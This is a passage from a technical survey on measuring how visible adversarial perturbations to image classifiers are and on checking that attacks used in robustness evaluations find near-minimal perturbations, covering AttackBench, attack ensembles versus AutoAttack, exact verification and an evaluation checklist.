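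If a norm matched human vision, all just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from it. For a photograph of a macaw, the median L2 distance at which people noticed a change was 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale for a PGD perturbation, and 4,402 when every value moved by the same amount towards mid-grey. These distances correspond to peak signal-to-noise ratios of about 42 dB and 29.5 dB.

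Other comparisons show that no pixel norm accurately measures how noticeable a change is. In the cat image, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, but at 62 levels when they were scattered at random. If each value changes by the same amount, the two patterns are equal in size under every pixel norm. In the panda image, people noticed a change to a square in the middle at 6 levels and a change to the whole image at 9.5, although the second change is larger under any pixel norm.

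Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet attacks, on images of the same size, averaged 54.6 dB for random targets and 47.4 dB for the hardest ones. Both averages indicate less distortion than the 42 dB figure, so most of those perturbations would probably have gone unnoticed. However, this comparison relies on one photograph and a different attack.

None of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested matched human perception well. The L3 norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, varied least across the just-noticeable images, followed by SSIM. That ranking depends partly on their choice to make the measures comparable by dividing each by the photograph's distance from a black image. Distances in Inception v3's last hidden layer did worst.

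The poor result for network features seems to contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 between visibility and LPIPS computed with AlexNet. They showed people two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and collected about 14,000 answers on whether the images were the same. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network matched the answers better than L2 did.

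The two studies' different networks probably explain much of their disagreement. Sen and colleagues took their features from the network the attacks targeted, and those attacks are designed to change its late layers. For the macaw, the just-noticeable PGD images had a median feature distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. Laidlaw and colleagues used several layers of a separate network and compared only the averages for whole attacks.

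Norms were also a poor guide in two other studies from 2019. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the L1 ranking. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues published a database of human quality scores for adversarial images and used it to test 15 image-quality measures as replacements for norms. Anyone proposing a new measure can check it against those scores without recruiting viewers.

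### Why robust models need more visible changes

Adversarial training tends to make the margin fall more slowly as the image changes. If the gradient of a linear classifier halves and the margin stays the same, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class doubles in L2 norm, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the adversarial image by about 6 dB.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 1, which keeps PSNR at or above 34.9 dB. The attack fooled an ordinary network on every image, but a network trained against L2 attacks still classified 47.8% correctly. To fool the second network on those remaining images, an attacker would have to accept lower image quality or find a better attack. The network trained against attacks was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 85.0% compared with 94.8% for the ordinary one.

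Adversarially trained networks also take larger perturbations to fool when size is measured by a perceptual distance. When Rony and colleagues used ALMA to minimise colour difference on ImageNet, the median colour difference was about ten times larger for the two adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary one.

Large enough perturbations also make people misclassify images. When Sharif and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks at an L∞ distance of 0.1, people's accuracy fell from 91% to 79%, even on images optimised to resemble the originals. An attack's image quality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was attacked, and averaging over ordinary and robust models can hide most of the difference in quality between them.

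### Plotting success against quality

A result such as "100% success at 44.5 dB" is a single point. If one attack succeeds more often and another leaves cleaner images, two such points can't show which is stronger. A curve of success against quality can:

1. Run every attack on the same images, save the results as 8-bit files and measure the saved versions.
2. For each image, record the best quality at which the attack achieved its goal, whether that is any wrong label, a chosen label or an error on a second model.
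3. For each quality level, plot the share of all attacked images with an example at least that good. Failures stay in the total.
4. Draw a separate curve for each model.

Suppose an attack on five CIFAR-10 images finds adversarial examples at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and fails on the fifth image. These distances correspond to PSNR values of 48.9, 45.3, 40.9 and 35.8 dB. The success rate is 40% if the attacker requires a PSNR of at least 45 dB, 60% at 40 dB and 80% at 35 dB. The average distance over the four successes, 0.475, doesn't reflect the failure.

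For a minimum-norm L2 attack, the curve of success rate against PSNR is the robust accuracy curve flipped vertically, with the distances converted to decibels, so it needs no extra runs. An SSIM or LPIPS curve from the same run can understate what an attacker could do, because the attack kept the example with the smallest L2 perturbation, which may not be the one that looks best. The attack should optimise the plotted quality measure, or at least use it to choose among the successful images it finds.

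Running the attack at several values of a setting such as κ, c or λ and plotting the success rate against the median image quality shows the trade-off. The median should count failed attacks as having the worst possible quality. A value is a poor choice if another value gives both higher success and higher quality.

The curve also lets an evaluator compare attacks at equal image quality. Shirian and Vadaei's published results compare their guided attack with Auto-PGD only at equal L1 budgets. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator could shrink the guided attack's budget until its SSIM matched Auto-PGD's 0.981, then check whether its success rate still exceeded Auto-PGD's 11.5%. If it did, the guidance would help even an attacker who cares about appearance.

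If the question is whether people would notice a perturbation, it is best to plot attack success against the share of viewers who do. Laidlaw and colleagues did this and found that their two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA, were the strongest at a given visibility, while L2 was the strongest of the five older types. Each attack faced a network trained to resist that same attack, so the plot ranks combinations of attack and defence. To rank the attacks alone, an evaluator would run them all against one network, and would also show viewers some pairs of identical images to measure how often they report a difference that isn't there.

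## Checking whether a perturbation is close to minimal

An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so a weak attack can make any model look robust. Evaluators therefore need evidence about the attack as well as the model.

### A failure on MNIST

In their ALMA experiments, Rony and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, an MNIST network trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.4. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, succeeded on less than 3% of the test images, and the network may have misclassified some of those even without an attack. ALMA succeeded on every test image.

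| Attack | Iterations | Success rate | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 2.61% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 10,000 | 2.63% | – |
| FMN | 1,000 | 89.08% | 1.34 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 99.27% | **0.97** |
| FAB | 1,000 | 99.98% | 3.34 |
| ALMA | 100 | 98.90% | 4.96 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | **100%** | 1.26 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack found no adversarial example for about 97% of the images, even though a large enough perturbation can fool any classifier. An evaluator who ran only this attack would wrongly conclude that those images have no adversarial example at any distance. Running the attack for longer would not have exposed the problem, since ten times as many iterations raised the success rate by only 0.02 points.

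A high success rate doesn't show that the perturbations are small, either. FAB succeeded on almost every image, but its median distance was more than three times DDN's. DDN's median was also 23% lower than ALMA's, even though ALMA succeeded on every image. Under L1, FAB had a success rate of 99.99% and a median of 111, while FMN had a success rate of 88% and a median of 3.5.

### Symptoms of a failing attack

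*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents automatic tests for six common problems. The thresholds below come from that paper.

| Symptom | Test | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradients | The gradient has length zero, or computing it returns an error | Attack the logits, or substitute a simple derivative for the step that blocks the gradient |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random changes |
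| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Store the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Run more iterations or take larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The example fools a simplified stand-in for the defended model but not the model itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
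| Failure with no size limit | The attack finds nothing even when any valid image is allowed | Change the loss |

The first two tests come before the main attack because running the attack on a whole test set is pointless if the gradients carry no information. These tests need only about ten images, and the last test also needs only a few. For a minimum-norm attack, it is natural for the unfinished-search test to track the smallest distance found so far instead of the loss.

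To check whether the tests would have caught real mistakes, Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven defences, using 100 images for each. Robust accuracies were between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and at most 9% after the fixes. For one defence, which combined several networks, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. The tests found no problems for two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

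Some widely used code discarded successful adversarial examples. The PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last image of the run, even if it was correctly classified and an earlier one was misclassified. Against a defence that randomly transforms its input, this fault discarded a success for 33% of the images.

The test with no size limit also raised an alarm for six more defences attacked with Auto-PGD, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. An alarm shows that the attack has a problem, but not how far robust accuracy would fall under a better one, and later results suggest that this varies a great deal. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 defences from two of the same research groups, led by Stutz and Rebuffi, at the same L∞ limit of 8/255, though the networks may not be identical. Robust accuracy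 for the Stutz defence was 90% in the earlier test and 0% in the later one. For the Rebuffi defence, it was 64% to 65% in the earlier test and 61.9% in the later one, a difference that the small sample could explain.

### More steps, more starts and weaker rivals

A simple check for convergence is to double the number of iterations and see whether the results improve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this and also suggests plotting attack success against iterations to check that the curve levels off. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, attacks with full access to the model usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, although some defences have required a million. Stopping too early can leave the perturbation much larger than necessary. On CROWN-IBP, ALMA's median distance after 100 iterations was four times its median after 1,000.

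Restarting the search from random points tests whether its result depends on the starting point. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using several starts per image can raise the success rate by 10% or more. If a few restarts raise it that much, a few more will probably find even smaller perturbations.

Failing to find a smaller perturbation with random starting steps is weaker evidence than finding one. On their small MNIST network, Carlini and colleagues found that such steps barely helped Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though an exact solver had shown that some of its perturbations were far from minimal. When they began with a small step towards the solver's answer, gradient descent reached the minimum. Random steps rarely led the attack to the right region, which is unsurprising in a space with 784 dimensions.

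Comparison with weaker methods can also reveal gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several results that should not occur if the gradients are useful:

- A single gradient step does better than an iterative attack.
- An attack that uses only the model's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples within a limit where the gradient attack finds none.
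- A much larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

### Scoring an attack against the best known distances

Attacks often fail on different images, so the best available estimate for each image is the smallest distance that any of them finds. Scionis and colleagues call the robust accuracy curve built from these distances the attack frontier. The optimality index measures how close a single attack comes to it:

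index = (a₀·ε₀ − A) / (a₀·ε₀ − A*).

Here a₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas from 0 to ε₀ under the attack's curve and the frontier, respectively. If an attack never succeeds within ε₀, the area under its curve is a₀·ε₀ and it scores 0%. An attack that matches the frontier scores 100%.

Suppose two attacks run on five images, the first of which the classifier already gets wrong:

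| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *Area up to 0.7* | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| *Index* | 90% | 80% | 100% |

The frontier reaches zero at 0.7, so ε₀ = 0.7. Each area is the average of the distances, with distances above 0.7 counted as 0.7. For attack A, this is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7)/5 = 0.38. The accuracy is 0.8, so a₀·ε₀ = 0.56. Attack A's index is therefore (0.56 − 0.38)/(0.56 − 0.36) = 90%.

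Attack A would have the same index even if it had failed on the fifth image, because the area is computed only up to a perturbation size of 0.7. Evaluations should therefore report the index alongside the success rate with no limit on perturbation size.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues introduced the index in *AttackBench* and used it to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Their printed formula uses the accuracy at ε₀, which is zero on the frontier, but it should use the accuracy on unaltered images. They tested five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments in total, although the figures for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650. The benchmark software counts each attack's queries and stores the best image the attack produces, so an implementation that returns its last image is still evaluated on its best one.

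No implementation matched the frontier on every model. The highest average indices on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for σ-zero under L0, 93.2% for PDPGD under L1, 92.9% for DDN under L2 and 97.6% for a targeted version of Auto-PGD under L∞. The leading attacks on ImageNet scored about 98% or more under every norm. Nearly all the top attacks rescaled their gradients or otherwise made step size independent of gradient size, and none of those ranked first kept a fixed step size.

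At the other end of the ranking, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on perturbation size, so every model would have looked robust to an evaluator who used only this attack.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack is best in every case, so evaluators usually combine several. The standard combination is Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack's settings are preset. Each run tests only one limit on perturbation size, so a full robust accuracy curve requires many runs.

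In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published ensembles that estimate the whole curve within a fixed number of queries. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They built the ensembles on 17 of the models and held back the other 13 for testing:

1. Run each of seven minimum-norm attacks for up to 1,000 queries and record its best distances along the way. Repeat with five random starts, if the attack supports them, and with each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as the target.
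2. Begin with an empty ensemble. For every possible addition, calculate how much it would raise the average index per extra query.
3. Make the best addition, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

The ensembles were saved at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the one before it, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

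The procedure divided the largest budget by running APGDmin, the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, with two different losses and the other attacks with their default settings. It changed the defaults only for PDPGD under L0.

| Norm | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| L1 | APGDmin with cross-entropy 5,000 and with DLR 4,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin with DLR 1,800 and with cross-entropy 1,100 |
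| L∞ | APGDmin with DLR 4,300 and with cross-entropy 3,200; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

Restarts and targeted runs took more than 70% of the queries under every norm. DDN received no queries, although it had the highest L2 score in AttackBench. An attack improves an ensemble only if it finds smaller perturbations than the other members on some images, so a strong attack can be redundant.

### Results against AutoAttack

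The next table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. "Equal or better" is the number of models on which the ensemble at least matched AutoAttack.

| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | Equal or better, whole curve | Equal or better, standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

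With 4,000 queries, the ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack's curve on 12 models under L2, but on only 8 under L1. Average indices on the held-out models were within 0.4 points of those on the training models, so the procedure did not overfit. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with, but the L0 ensemble's index was between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out model.

The ensemble's advantage is least certain under L∞. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten size limits, which can shift the area under the curve slightly. At the standard L∞ limit, which needs no interpolation, the ensemble left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack, which used at most 6,691 queries per image on these models. AutoAttack is therefore still the better choice for a single test at that limit. At the standard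 L1 and L2 limits, the ensembles left robust accuracy 0.6 and 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did.

The smaller query budgets are useful for screening new defences because more queries can lower a robust accuracy curve but never raise it. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the new defence will still rank lower after 12,000 queries. In one L∞ example, this settled the ranking with a third of the usual queries. The ranking doesn't prove that the older defence is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

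Scionis and colleagues also used the 12,000-query ensembles to rank defences without relying on one size limit. For each image, they took the largest distance that any defence achieved, and combined these distances into a single curve. They scored each defence by the area under its own curve as a share of the area under the combined curve. The ranking changed sharply with the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that came first under L∞ was in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

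### What the index cannot show

The index compares an attack with the best perturbations found so far, which may all be larger than the true minimum. In the five-image example, suppose the true minimum for each image is half the best distance in the table. The frontier would then reach zero at 0.35, and attack A's index would drop from 90% to 30% without any change in its results.

An attack can also score near 100% on the index and still miss adversarial examples that another attack finds. On one ImageNet model under L∞, the 12,000-query ensemble scored 99.4%. At the standard perturbation limit, it left 33.1% of the 1,000 images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 32.2%. So for at least nine images, AutoAttack found an adversarial example within the limit and the ensemble did not.

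Attacks that work in similar ways are likely to miss the same adversarial examples. Every attack in the 2026 pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients. If every attack in a pool fails for that reason, the distances they find may agree closely and still be far too large. An attack that does not use gradients, such as Square, provides a partial check.

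### Exact minima on small networks

Exact verification does not depend on other attacks. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that any solution the solver finds is an adversarial example, and that if none exists within the limit, the solver proves it.

For a ReLU network, the solver represents each unit's on/off state as a 0-or-1 variable. It divides the possible combinations into groups and discards any group that can't contain a closer adversarial example than the best one so far. It stops when the best example's distance from the original input meets the proven lower bound for any adversarial example.

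*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports the largest comparison of this kind in the literature covered here. It used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Some of the networks were adversarially trained. For each image, the researchers kept the smallest L∞ distance found by a pool of six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, plus random noise. They then ran the exact solver MIPVerify.

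On average, the pool's distances were 4.1% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. The gap was smaller than one pixel level, 1/255, in 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases. With faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, and the gaps were 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The full experiment with the solver took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one hour on one processor core for each pair of image and network.

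These averages leave out the cases the solver could not finish, 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If those images are also harder for attacks, the real gaps are larger. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak classifiers, with accuracies between 32% and 56%, and none had a defence designed to mask gradients. The results are good evidence that a varied pool works well on ordinary small networks, but they can't rule out a failure like the one on CROWN-IBP.

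A single attack can be less dependable than a pool of attacks. In the 2017 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, when Carlini and Wagner's attack found a perturbation far from minimal for one target class, its perturbations for the image's other target classes were often far from minimal too. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results. A poor result on one target is therefore a good reason to rerun the attack on the others.

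Exact minima can also confirm that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 35 cases that the solver finished for both. Adversarial training raised the average minimum L∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's average distances were 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so its estimate of the improvement was nearly right.

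### A checklist

1. **Test the code on known answers.** The two-pixel classifier is enough to catch sign errors. UG100, a dataset from *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, provides the exact solver's adversarial examples for small networks, along with those from the attack pool.
2. **Inspect the gradients.** On about ten images, count the gradients that are zero and check whether tiny random changes make the loss jump.
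3. **Remove the size limit.** If success is below 100%, change the loss, the step size or the attack before measuring any distances.
4. **Keep the closest success.** Store it during the run, and check the label again after saving the image.
5. **Double the iterations.** Continue until neither the success rate nor the median distance improves noticeably.
6. **Add random starts and target classes.** Try them on a sample first, and use them on every image if the distances fall.
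7. **Run attacks of different kinds.** Include at least one that uses no gradients, and keep the smallest distance for each image.
8. **Solve a small version exactly.** If the defence also works on a small network, compare the attack's distances there with the true minima.
9. **Report enough to repeat the test.** Give the full robust accuracy curve, the success rate with no size limit, the number of queries, the library version and the settings, and describe the distances as upper bounds.
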